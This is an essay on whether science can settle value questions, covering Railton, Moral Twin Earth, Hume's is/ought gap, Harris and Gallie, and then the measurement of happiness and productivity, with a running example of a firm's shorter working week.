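### What a better-informed person would want for you

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), starts from a single person's good, which is closer to what the woman is asking about. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with perfect reasoning and full knowledge of his own body, character and circumstances, and he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton defines something as good for a person if it would satisfy an interest of this kind.

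The relevant wishes are those Lonnie-Plus would have if he were about to be in Lonnie's position. What he wants for himself now may be quite different, since he has no use for more information and Lonnie badly needs some. The facts about Lonnie's body and tastes, rather than Lonnie-Plus's wishes, make clear fluids good for Lonnie. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want.

Railton thinks people often move towards their own good without understanding it. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys a bottle of 7-Up because the familiar sign attracts him, and by the next morning he has recovered. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help. If desires generally develop this way, Railton says, we should expect people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and to improve with experience. We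 should also expect similar people to have similar values, and people to agree most where they are most alike and trial and error works well. Researchers could test each of these predictions, though Railton offers them only as consistent with common opinion.

Under this theory, the woman could investigate which of her present wishes depend on a mistake by looking at what happened to people like her who changed course. She could not simply become fully informed and then see what she wanted. Railton admits that giving someone that much information may alter the preferences it was supposed to reveal, just as asking people about their preferences can alter what they say.

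It still makes sense to ask Moore's question: "My fully informed self would want this for me, but is it good for me?" Railton's definition is also distantly related to the "desire to desire" that Moore had rejected. Railton replies that questions like this can never be closed, because no one can prove or disprove a definition. He calls his definitions "reforming", which makes them similar to what Carnap called explication. They should keep enough of the old meaning to serve the same purpose in our lives, and they should help researchers build good theories. If a definition fails at either, the reformer has a reason to start again.

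This claim is more modest than the claim that science has discovered the good. Data could show that Railton's definition is useless for explaining anything, and could show what it implies for Lonnie. But such data would not count against a critic who thinks that a person's good may include things that even a fully informed version of them would not care about, such as not being a coward.

Railton defines moral rightness in a related way, as what would be rational from a standpoint that counts the interests of everyone affected impartially. He looks for support in social history. Groups whose interests a society ignores can withhold cooperation or rebel, which puts pressure on the society to make its rules more impartial. This pressure may explain why rules against aggression are stronger and more widely accepted than principles of redistribution. But only groups able to cause trouble can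 exert it, so it would not help future generations. Railton also concedes that his evidence is too coarse to show whether the impartial standpoint should only maximise people's good or also take account of how that good is distributed, which is the subject of much of the argument about justice.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned Putnam's story against Boyd. Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

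1. On Moral Twin Earth people use the word "good" much as we do. They apply it to actions, people and institutions, they usually try to do what they call good, and they give it great weight in deciding how to act.
2. Suppose that the property regulating our use of "good" is that of producing the most happiness overall.
3. Suppose that a different property regulates theirs, that of following a rule which one could will everybody to follow.
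4. On the causal theory, our "good" and their "good" then refer to different properties.
5. An Earthling now says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says that it would not. If step 4 is right, both may be speaking the truth, and they disagree no more than two people who use "bank" for a riverside and a place to keep money.
6. But they do seem to disagree. So the causal theory, which works for "water", gives the wrong result for "good".

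The example is persuasive because it differs from the case of water. If a visitor from Putnam's planet insisted that a glass of H2O was not water, a chemist could explain that the visitor's word "water" refers to XYZ, and the disagreement would end. But the Earthling and the Twin Earthling would still have to decide what to do about the innocent person, even after learning that different properties had shaped their moral vocabularies.

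Pekka Väyrynen's own reply uses a condition that Boyd's critics often overlook. In Boyd's theory, a word refers to moral goodness only if the people who use it can learn more about moral goodness as they go on reasoning. Suppose both communities went on reasoning carefully and without bias. If their judgements converged, the same property was probably regulating both words from the start and the communities merely had rival theories of it, so Boyd can accept that they disagree. If their judgements never converged, at least one community has been failing to learn about moral goodness despite being in contact with it all along. Perhaps it started with much worse beliefs, its methods are unreliable, or it uses "good" for some other purpose. Väyrynen argues that once we add any of these explanations, it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing.

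This is a strong defence of Boyd's theory of reference. It also shows a difference from Putnam's case, since nobody on Earth has encountered XYZ, whereas both moral communities encounter acts that increase happiness and acts that follow universal rules. But it is less helpful to anyone who hoped science would settle the argument. If the communities never converge, each can claim to be the one learning about goodness, and a study of what regulates each community's word would only confirm that different things regulate them.

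Others doubt that step 6 follows from the appearance of disagreement. Väyrynen mentions a proposal by David Plunkett and Tim Sundell that people can genuinely disagree even when they use a word with different meanings. The two speakers might be disagreeing about which acts to praise and permit, and each might be arguing for a use of "good" that matches their view. That would rescue the causal theory, but the dispute would then be over a question that no finding about reference could answer. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that our intuitions about such an exotic case are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons have defended them against his argument in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

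In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997) gives the most direct reply to the comparison with water. He agrees that something in the world regulates our moral words, but points out that we do not defer to scientists about it. We accept a chemist's report that a clear liquid is not water, but when we change our minds about what is just, it is because our moral theory has changed, and science matters to the extent that the theory makes it relevant. He therefore suggests that the kinds regulating our moral beliefs matter for what we ought to do or value, and need not matter for causal explanation. If this is right, someone could discover what justice is, but she would have to do moral philosophy to recognise the discovery.

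### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume had noticed a related difficulty in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which he published in 1739 and 1740. Writers on morality, he complained, begin with statements about what is the case and then slip into statements about what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. Take the firm that gave its office staff a shorter week:

- The warehouse staff work eight hours a week more than the office staff.
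- So the firm ought to shorten the warehouse week.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise. It would follow if we added the premise that the firm ought to give all its employees the same hours, but this is another "ought", and the director rejects it. More facts about hours, moods or opinions would not help, since none of them contains the missing premise.

In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers that this gap is less unusual than it looks, because scientific theories do not follow deductively from the evidence either. However many pieces of copper expand when heated, it is logically possible that the next piece will not. It is also logically possible that Regnault's air thermometers all agreed by accident. Evidence can still strongly support a theory without entailing it, and Anderson thinks it can support a value judgement in the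 same way.

A. J. Ayer wrote that moral argument is possible "only if some system of values is presupposed". Railton replies that the same is true of scientific argument, because evidence gives people no compelling reason to accept a hypothesis unless they already care about such things as predictive success.

Anderson's answer refutes the common argument that because no set of facts entails a value judgement, no fact is evidence for one. It also helps Boyd, who never claimed to deduce that goodness is a cluster of human needs. He could offer this as the best explanation of how people use the word, just as chemists offered H2O as the best explanation of how water behaves.

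Still, people cross the two gaps differently. Evidence supports a theory only given background assumptions, and when physicists dispute an assumption, they can often get around it by using a standard they share, as Regnault did with thermometers. Suppose that most people who move to a 32-hour week say a year later that they would never go back. This is evidence that the shorter week is good for them if we assume that lasting satisfaction is a sign of a good life. Someone who thinks that people easily grow satisfied with too little will reject that assumption, partly because of a value judgment. To test it, we would need some other sign of a good life, and people may disagree about that too.

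This makes the task difficult but doesn't prove it impossible. Early thermometers had no independent standard either, and Anderson believes that people's experience of living by their values can correct those values. Her answer establishes that such evidence is possible, but its strength will depend on the value assumptions that a particular audience already shares.

### Harris and the starting premise

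The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris went further in *The Moral Landscape* (2010), arguing that science can determine human values. He imagines a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If the word "bad" means anything, Harris says, it applies to this world, so any change that makes it less terrible is an improvement. He argues that facts about brains and societies determine which changes would do that, and that science, in a broad sense that includes any careful reasoning from evidence, can therefore identify them.

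Many critics objected that Harris's crucial premise is not a scientific finding. Ryan Born made this objection in the essay that won Harris's contest for the best critique of the book. Born argued that science can show us how to increase well-being, but not that well-being is the only thing of value or that we ought to maximise it. Harris, he said, had to assume both before any research could begin.

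Harris replied that a science of morality should not have to meet a higher standard than other sciences, which all rest on assumptions they cannot prove. Someone who places no value on evidence or logical consistency cannot do physics, and no experiment will change their mind. Medicine assumes that health is worth having, and a patient who claimed to prefer constant vomiting would not show that medicine is unscientific.

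He is right that a field can rest on a value judgement and still be a science. But this supports the claim that science can discover how to reach a goal once people agree on it, which is a smaller claim than the one in his subtitle. In medicine, people usually agree on the goal. Where they don't, as when a dying patient must choose between a longer life and a more comfortable one, a trial can show what each treatment does but not which result is better.

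The thought experiment doesn't narrow the disagreement much. In a world where everyone suffers as much as possible, people are in pain, dissatisfied with their lives, and unable to achieve anything or get what they deserve. Every theory of well-being condemns that world, and so does nearly every theory of justice, so the example can't help us choose among them. The firm's mixed results are harder to judge, because someone who accepts that universal agony is bad can still call the shorter week an improvement, no improvement, or an injustice.

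### Is justice essentially contested?

Perhaps the disagreement will never end. At the start of *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie listed three things a philosopher might do about a disputed word: discover a meaning everyone can accept, propose one, or explain why the dispute is bound to continue. Boyd hopes to discover such a meaning, Railton proposes one, and Gallie set out to explain why the dispute would continue.

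His model was an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and others on swerve or spin. Each has supporters who call it the true champion and try to persuade the rest. They are arguing about the same thing, because every team learned the game by imitating the same admired players of the past, and each believes it is carrying on what was best in their play.

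Gallie drew seven conditions from this. The first five define an essentially contested concept, and the last two are meant to distinguish such a concept from a muddle in which people use one word for several different things. He applied the conditions in detail to art and democracy but not to justice, where they give mixed results.

| Gallie's condition | Does justice meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The word credits something with value | Yes. To call a pay scale just is normally to approve of it |
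| What it values has several parts | Yes. Pay, hours, procedures and help for those in need all matter |
| People can rank the parts differently without contradiction | Yes. Some put merit first and others need |
| New circumstances may change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Few people in 1800 thought about parental leave |
| Each side knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their reasons | Often |
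| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
| Competition between the sides plausibly keeps up or develops what was best in the example | Unknown |

Gallie found only two main conceptions of social justice in popular use. In the first, people should receive what their merits have earned. In the second, people cooperate to provide everyone with the necessities of a worthwhile life, and whoever cooperates should have a share. He saw both in the Bible, in the parables of the talents and the vineyard, and in the way parents sometimes tell a child to show what she can do and sometimes to pitch in for the family. A director who reserves the shorter week for the most productive staff would fit the first conception quite well, as would a warehouse worker who says that everybody contributes fit the second.

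The common example is harder to find. For democracy, Gallie pointed to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and noted that many movements claim to be inspired by the French Revolution. For justice, one might suggest the abolition of slavery. Those who base justice on merit can admire it because slaves were robbed of their earnings, and those who base justice on need can admire it because slaves were denied a decent life. But Aristotle defended slavery, and we think he was wrong about justice, not that he was discussing something else. People can apparently share the concept without sharing the example, so Gallie's sixth condition, which requires a common example, is either too strict or needs a looser reading. Gallie admitted that none of his cases fits all seven conditions perfectly.

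Justice may not be "essentially" contested. Gallie argues that there is no general principle for deciding which use is best, and that new circumstances may always bring out unsuspected merits in a rival view. This shows that no victory is guaranteed to last, but one still could. The argument over slavery suggests that some parts of the dispute can end for practical purposes. Boyd instead attributes long disagreements to the difficulty of studying human societies and to powerful groups that distort the results. He believes that if people agreed on all the non-moral facts, almost all the moral disagreements of ordinary life would disappear.

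To decide between Gallie and Boyd, one would look for disputes that continue after the parties have accepted the same facts. The argument over the shorter week was constructed to be such a dispute, so it is a poor test, and nobody has checked how often real disputes are like it. It does show that such a dispute is coherent. "Essentially" is therefore justified in a weaker sense than Gallie's, because people can disagree about ordinary cases such as pay and working hours, not just borderline ones, without either side misunderstanding the word or overlooking a fact. Gallie's stronger claim that the disagreement is endless is a prediction about future argument, which he had no way of establishing.

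He thought that evidence could still change minds in the meantime. An impressive performance by the fast bowlers may convert a wavering supporter of another team, and the conversion can be reasonable even though the same performance leaves more committed supporters unmoved. Suppose the director excluded the warehouse mainly because it has to stay open, and a trial shows that it can stay open on a 32-hour week. He would then have good reason to reconsider, but a colleague who thinks the office staff simply earned their free day would not.

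Gallie also allowed that "analysis or experiment" might show a disputed concept to be merely confused. People have then been using one word for two things, and can stop arguing once they distinguish them. Happiness is an obvious candidate, since someone can be in a good mood but dissatisfied with their life. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring both mood and life satisfaction.

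## What have studies of happiness settled about what happiness is?

Researchers mainly use three conceptions of happiness or well-being. They measure each with a different kind of question, and the same person can score high on one and low on another. Distinguishing mood from life satisfaction clears up one confusion, but someone still has to decide which of the two to report when a government asks whether a policy makes people happier.

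### Three conceptions and their questions

*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares two ways of measuring emotional well-being. In experience sampling, an app asks people several times a day, "How do you feel right now?" They answer on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Interviewers for the polling company Gallup instead ask, "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?" They then name feelings such as enjoyment and worry, and people answer yes or no.

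*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) uses a standard question for life satisfaction, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Gallup's world survey asks for a similar judgement by having people imagine a ladder, whose top step is the "best possible life for you" and whose bottom step is the worst, and say which step they are standing on (White, 2014, *The Problems with Measuring and Using Happiness for Policy Purposes*).

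Flourishing means living well in a fuller sense, which may include having a purpose, using one's abilities, getting on with others and running one's own life. Psychologists who favour this conception often trace it to Aristotle. They still rely on what people say about themselves, but ask about particular things they consider important for a good life. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, give the example "Do you feel in control of your circumstances?"

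A junior doctor might feel tired and anxious for most of the day, judge that her life is going well, and be learning faster than ever before. Whether she is happy depends on which conception of happiness one uses. Prinzing points out in *Positive psychology is value-laden* that when psychologists argue about which conception is best, they repeat an old dispute among philosophers. Those who study flourishing say there is more to a good life than pleasure and satisfaction. Their opponents answer that a researcher's list of good things may have little to do with what a particular person values.

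### How psychologists validate a life-satisfaction scale

Ed Diener and colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. It consists of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", and people rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. To show that the total score measured life satisfaction, the psychologists followed the usual steps of construct validation, which Alexandrova and Haybron describe.

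1. The psychologists defined the construct as a judgement about one's conditions and goals, as opposed to a feeling.
2. They chose the statements and a way of scoring them.
3. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding out whether answers to different questions rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the answers. If the five answers had nothing in common, no factor would account for much more than 20 percent. A figure of 66 percent corresponds to a correlation of around 0.6 between any two of the statements.
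4. They compared the scores with those from other questionnaires. As they expected, the correlations were high with questionnaires that also asked for a judgement of one's life, and lower with those that asked only about feelings or self-esteem.
5. They compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from a long interview. The correlation was 0.43, which psychologists consider adequate. It means that either measure accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the other.

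The interviewers in Illinois rated how active the people had remained and how far they directed their own learning. The correlation of 0.43 with these ratings supports the scale only if active, self-directed old people are more satisfied than others. That seems likely, but anyone who thinks a quiet old age is just as satisfying would have predicted a lower correlation and would not be reassured by this one.

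Data have settled some doubts about such scales. *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* reports that researchers have been unable to replicate well-known early experiments in which people reported greater satisfaction with their lives if they had just found a dime, or if a disabled person was in the room. Judgements of a whole life would be poor evidence of anything lasting if they were so easily swayed. Later research also found that people generally recover from the death of a spouse, though slowly, but find it very hard to get over divorce, serious disability or unemployment. This corrected the claim that people soon return to their old level of well-being after almost any change.

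### The charge that validation avoids theory

Alexandrova and Haybron accept the logic of construct validation, which resembles the way physicists arrived at trustworthy thermometers. But they object that psychologists in practice ignore the evidence from philosophical arguments about what makes a life go well. They call this practice "theory avoidant" and describe two ways it goes wrong.

Psychologists may not know which correlations a good measure of happiness ought to have. Life evaluations and reports of feelings both correlate with many things that plausibly matter, so both can pass the usual tests, but they correlate with different things. In a worldwide survey that Diener and others analysed in 2010, life evaluations were more closely related to material prosperity. Feelings were more closely related to whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on, had learned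 something new, had done what they do best, and had chosen how to spend their time. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income, freedom and good government. But if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, this may only mean that well-being depends less on such circumstances than people suppose. And if respect and friendship matter more than money, the survey results are a reason to prefer the measure of feelings.

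Psychologists may also measure the wrong things. PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, asks people how much they feel enthusiastic, alert, attentive, determined and so on. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistical information. The resulting questionnaire leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety, stress and tranquillity. Alexandrova and Haybron allow that PANAS may still be a reasonable guide to well-being, but serenity surely counts for more than attentiveness, and the designers' procedure could not take this into account.

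They therefore want psychologists to assess what they call normative validity, or how well a measure of happiness reflects the reasons why happiness matters. At least, it should count against a scale if what it measures is unimportant under every theory of well-being. This requirement would count against a questionnaire that asked mostly about alertness, but it would not help anyone choose between a good measure of feelings and a good measure of life satisfaction, because a respectable theory supports each.

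Diener and colleagues thought they could avoid the choice by letting people judge their own lives by their own standards. Prinzing replies that any particular measure will still contradict some people's standards. A workaholic may care about promotion but not pleasant feelings, so a score that includes feelings misrepresents how well he is doing by his own standards. Asking only for an overall judgement doesn't solve the problem, because some people care only about pleasant experience, and they may misremember it. Memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moments and its end, so someone who had a good year and a bad fortnight may wrongly report that the year went badly. The popular view that each person's own standard should count is also a value judgement.

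Suppose psychologists took this advice and began with an explicit theory of well-being. Lange and Grünbaum (2023) argue in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* that validation could then answer a sceptic only if the sceptic agreed that data may revise the theory. In their example, researchers believe that university students do well when they develop their higher abilities, and they measure this by asking about self-discovery. They expect students with high scores to be in better emotional health, but these students are just as prone to depression and anxiety as the rest. A rival scale, based on the theory that well-being is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant states, correlates as expected with social life, income and life satisfaction. By the logic of construct validation, the researchers now have a reason to think the rival theory is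 right.

A philosopher who thinks a good life consists in developing one's abilities could accept every correlation and still conclude that students sometimes live well while miserable. Fred Feldman similarly says that questionnaires about satisfaction with different areas of life would measure the wrong thing even if psychologists fixed all their faults. Defenders of validation can reply that physicists made progress on temperature by revising theories and instruments together, but Lange and Grünbaum note that this assumes well-being resembles temperature in the relevant way, which Feldman would deny. Validation therefore works best among people who already roughly agree on what they are trying to measure.

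Theories of well-being sometimes agree on enough for researchers to measure it. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova compares a person's overall well-being to a stew, in which more of one ingredient does not always improve the whole. She doubts that any scale can measure overall well-being across a population, but thinks researchers can measure the well-being of particular groups in particular situations. For example, refugee children travelling alone in winter differ in many ways, but they all need safety, food and care. If they lack these, a researcher can say that they are doing badly without first deciding whether Aristotle or the hedonists are right about well-being.

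### Does more money make people happier?

The two sides in a dispute about income that began in 2010 agreed on what they were measuring. Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers that Gallup had collected from US residents in 2008 and 2009. They measured pleasant feeling by the share of yes answers to questions about happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling, and "blue" feeling by the answers about worry and sadness. Average emotional well-being rose with household income and then levelled off. The averages for people with incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 and for people with higher incomes were statistically indistinguishable. The famous threshold of $75,000 was the midpoint of the bracket below, $60,000 to $90,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* notes that above this threshold, people with higher incomes still evaluated their lives more favourably.

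Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, objected that yes-or-no questions about the past may not reveal what people felt. He instead used experience sampling, with an app that prompted 33,391 employed American adults to report how they felt, typically three times a day for several weeks. It collected about 1.7 million reports. Average feeling rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so a doubling of income went with about the same gain whether from $25,000 to $50,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. Killingsworth found that the line was as steep above $80,000 as below it.

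Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. They agreed that both studies had tried to measure emotional well-being, that experience sampling was the best way to measure it, and that a continuous scale was more sensitive than yes-or-no questions. They suspected that the levelling off was real but confined to an unhappy minority. To test this, they ranked people by happiness within each income bracket and calculated, at different points in the ranking, how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above $100,000.

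| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 percent, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among happier people it kept rising, and at the 85th percentile of happiness it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The slowdown in the first group and the faster rise near the top partly cancelled out, which helps explain why Killingsworth had found a straight line for the average.

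The reanalysis also explained the earlier result. At high incomes, people's average score on Gallup's questions about pleasant feelings was 89 percent of the maximum, so the questions could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare these questions to a memory test that almost every healthy person passes, which can measure dementia but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. In their view, Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness, and would probably have drawn the right conclusion if they had called it that.

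Data can therefore show that a number is mislabeled. This was possible here because everyone involved already accepted a definition of emotional well-being and a better way to measure it. The 1.7 million reports gave no reason to think that happiness is emotional well-being rather than life satisfaction. Someone who equates happiness with life satisfaction could have said in 2010 that happiness continued to rise with income above $75,000.

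Later critics think the reanalysis claimed too much. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, observes that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the app data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold, and it did jump among the least happy. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, a bent line did not fit clearly better than a straight one. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, add that the collaborators compared different people at different incomes, so they would need further assumptions to conclude that money relieves anyone's suffering.

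The finding that average feelings continue to improve at higher incomes has held up better. In 2026, *Economic development and emotional well-being* reported that across 33 European countries, emotional well-being was higher in richer countries and rose as a country's income rose. It measured feelings with several graded questions, and suggested that earlier studies found weaker links partly because their measures were poor. But the relationship is small. In the American app data, the correlation between income and average happiness was only 0.09, and the typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000.

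### How far apart are the answers?

Researchers have to assume something about the distances between answers to say that five points is a small difference, or even to calculate an average. Suppose people can give one of three answers, in order from least to most happy. Everyone in group A gives the middle answer. In group B, half give the lowest answer and half the highest. Which group is happier on average depends on whether the middle answer is closer in happiness to the lowest or the highest.

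| Values for the three answers | Average of A | Average of B | Happier group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 | A |

All three codings keep the answers in the right order, and the answers give us only that order. A's average minus B's is always half the gap between the lowest and middle answers minus half the gap between the middle and highest answers. A is therefore ahead if the first step is the bigger improvement, and B is ahead if the second is.

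Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that the problem is very general. People who give the same answer need not be equally happy, since "pretty happy" covers a range. Without assumptions about the spacing of the answers or where people lie within each range, a researcher can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if three conditions hold: nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. No comparison in the research they re-examined met these conditions.

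Economists usually deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. If both curves have exactly the same spread, the group with the higher average stays ahead however one stretches the scale. If the spreads differ at all, some stretching will reverse the order. For example, suppose group A has an average of 1 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, while group B has an average of 0.9 and a variance of 1.2. We can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each person's happiness *h* with *e* to the power *ch*, where a larger *c* means more stretching. For a bell curve with average *m* and variance *v*, the new average is *e* to the power (*cm* + *c*²*v*/2). When *c* is 1, the exponent is 1.5 for both groups. When *c* is 2, it is 4 for A and 4.2 for B, so B now has the higher average. This happens because B has more people far above the average, and stretching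 the top of the scale raises their happiness scores the most.

In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied this to nine well-known results. One was Richard Easterlin's observation that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that a country does not always become happier as it grows richer. If happiness follows a bell curve, American surveys from 1973 to 2006 fit this pattern, since average happiness was slightly lower in richer years. But the spread of happiness was also narrower in those years. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top gives more weight to the shrinking number of very unhappy people, and with enough stretching, average happiness rises with national income. The rise becomes statistically significant only after a good deal of stretching. Bond and Lang add that conclusions may depend on the social welfare function one adopts, which is how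 one weighs gains to different people. Someone who thinks that relieving misery matters most might stretch the bottom of the scale for that reason, whatever psychologists discover about the size of the steps.

Some spacings may still be more believable than others. In the latest version of their study, from June 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur report asking more than 1,100 adults in Britain and the United States how they had understood the numbers. After answering the question about life satisfaction, participants moved sliders until the gaps between the numbers 0 to 10 matched what they had had in mind. Each person's spacing was scored from 0, if all the gaps were equal, to 1, if a single gap took up the whole scale. The average among people who passed the checks was about 0.17, and around 36 percent said they had intended equal gaps. On the same measure, the coding 1, 2, 4 in the table would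 score 0.33.

Sliders show only how people think they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then give it in ordinary units. The spacing of the height ratings scored about 0.14. Height has the advantage of being physically measurable, but the result applies to life satisfaction only if people space their answers about it in much the same way.

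They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published economics papers on well-being. If any spacing is allowed, about 60 percent of the estimates can switch between positive and negative. With spacing as uneven as people typically reported, the share falls to about 25 percent, and almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant in the original papers can be reversed. Groups A and B in the table are unusual because they tie when the spacing is even, so the slightest unevenness puts one ahead.

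The relative sizes of effects are much less secure. For example, the estimated extra income needed to make up for being unemployed varies substantially even across realistic spacings. This matters to a ministry choosing between job training and cash payments, because it needs to know which does more good for the money.

Different people, or the same people at different times, may also use different standards when they rate their happiness, a difficulty that Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside. Bond and Lang point out that when a survey offers only three answers, nobody can tell whether men are happier than women or only call themselves happy more readily. Where the data allowed a test, they rejected the assumption that different groups report happiness in the same way, though the test assumes a particular family of curves for how happiness is distributed.

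Experiments have this problem too. *Well-being and Philosophy of Science* describes a randomised trial in which poor single mothers in Britain received job training and extra income. Their reported well-being fell, apparently because the programme raised their professional expectations and earning power. Random assignment gives good evidence that the programme caused the fall, but it doesn't show whether the women felt worse or had begun to judge the same life by a higher standard. Even if researchers knew that the women's standards had risen, they would still have to decide whether a woman who rates her life lower because she expects more from it is less happy.

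### What people take the words to mean

The ladder question leaves people to imagine their own best and worst possible lives, and White warns that these may differ greatly from person to person. In an example White cites from Carol Graham, who writes about the economics of happiness, a poor peasant may report great happiness because he is used to his circumstances or cannot imagine anything better, while a successful person may report little because she is always thinking about the next level. Because the two have different best lives in mind, the one who picks the higher step doesn't necessarily have the better life.

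People also differ in what they mean by "happiness". White describes a study in which the psychologists Luo Lu and Robin Gilmour asked American and Chinese students what happiness meant to them. The American students stressed individual and material concerns, while the Chinese students stressed communal and spiritual ones. If students from both groups rate their happiness as 7 out of 10, they may be rating different things.

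In experiments on the ordinary concept of happiness, Phillips and colleagues found that people are less willing to call someone happy if the person's life is immoral, even when the person's state of mind is the same. Prinzing adds that a less meaningful life has a similar effect, and uses these results to argue against psychologists who hope to avoid value judgements by studying only happiness, which they treat as a state of mind. If people are partly evaluating a life when they call someone happy, a purely psychological definition leaves out part of what they mean.

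Phillips and colleagues do not think psychologists must therefore change their definition, since a technical term need not match ordinary usage. Physicists define light without asking what the public thinks it is. Prinzing replies that people already care about happiness, and that psychologists encourage them to read the findings as being about what they care about. A newspaper reader who learns that swindlers are as happy as nurses will probably think the study found more than similar answers to questions about mood.

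Findings about usage can therefore show that a headline is misleading, and give a psychologist a good reason to write "in a better mood" instead of "happier". They can't show that she ought to include morality in her measure. She might decide that the ordinary word combines two things that are better kept separate, how a person feels and whether they deserve to feel that way, and that a doctor treating depression needs to know only how the patient feels. Prinzing would accept such a narrower definition only if it still captured why people care about happiness, which is mainly that they think it is good for them. To apply that test, the psychologist would again need a view about what is good for people, and not everyone would agree with it.

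## Is productivity a neutral quantity?

Measuring productivity requires judgement, even though it doesn't seem to require asking people how they feel or how they judge their lives, as measuring happiness does. Economists define productivity as output divided by the inputs used to produce it. If a workplace made one product using only labour, a researcher could count finished goods and hours worked. But most workplaces make more than one product and use other inputs too, so researchers must first decide what counts as output, what counts as an input, and how to add up each.

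### Two ratios

The simpler measure is labour productivity:

labour productivity = volume of output ÷ hours worked

"Volume" means the quantity of goods and services, adjusted for quality and changes in price. Dividing it by the number of workers instead of the hours worked gives a different figure, so the shorter week could make the same staff more productive per hour but less productive per worker.

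Labour productivity may rise because people work better or because their employer has bought better machines. Economists who want to separate the two use total factor productivity, also called multifactor productivity, which divides output by a combination of all the inputs. A common version has two inputs:

total factor productivity = *Y* ÷ (*K*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ)

Here *Y* is the volume of output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is hours worked, and *a* is the weight given to capital, usually its share of the income from production. Suppose *a* is 0.3, a factory installs 10 percent more machinery, hours stay the same and output rises by 6 percent. Labour productivity rises by 6 percent, but total factor productivity rises by only about 3 percent, because the extra machinery accounts for the rest of the increase in output.

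### Adding unlike products

The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international rules for economic statistics, points out that adding 10 tonnes of coal to 20 tonnes of sugar makes no economic sense. Statisticians therefore multiply each quantity by a price and add up the results. The choice of prices can decide whether productivity has risen or fallen.

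Suppose a factory makes products A and B. With the same number of hours, a new method raises output of A from 100 units to 120 and cuts output of B from 100 to 70.

| Prices of A and B | Old output | New output | Change in labour productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 200 | 190 | down 5% |
| 3 and 1 | 400 | 430 | up 7.5% |

The factory now makes 20 more units of A and 30 fewer of B, so productivity rises if A costs more than one and a half times as much as B, and falls if it costs less. If output of B had also risen, productivity would have gone up at any positive prices, and nobody would have needed to choose which prices to use.

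Prices may also change while the factory is changing its method. If A and B both cost 1 before and A costs 3 afterwards, a statistician who uses the old prices will report a fall of 5 percent (a Laspeyres index), and one who uses the new prices will report a rise of 7.5 percent (a Paasche index). The United Nations draft treats the two formulas as equally justifiable measures of price change. It also describes a compromise, the Fisher index, which is the square root of the two results multiplied together. For the factory, this is the square root of 0.95 × 1.075, or a rise of about 1 percent. The gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche results is usually much smaller in real data, partly because good practice is to update the prices every year and link the annual results.

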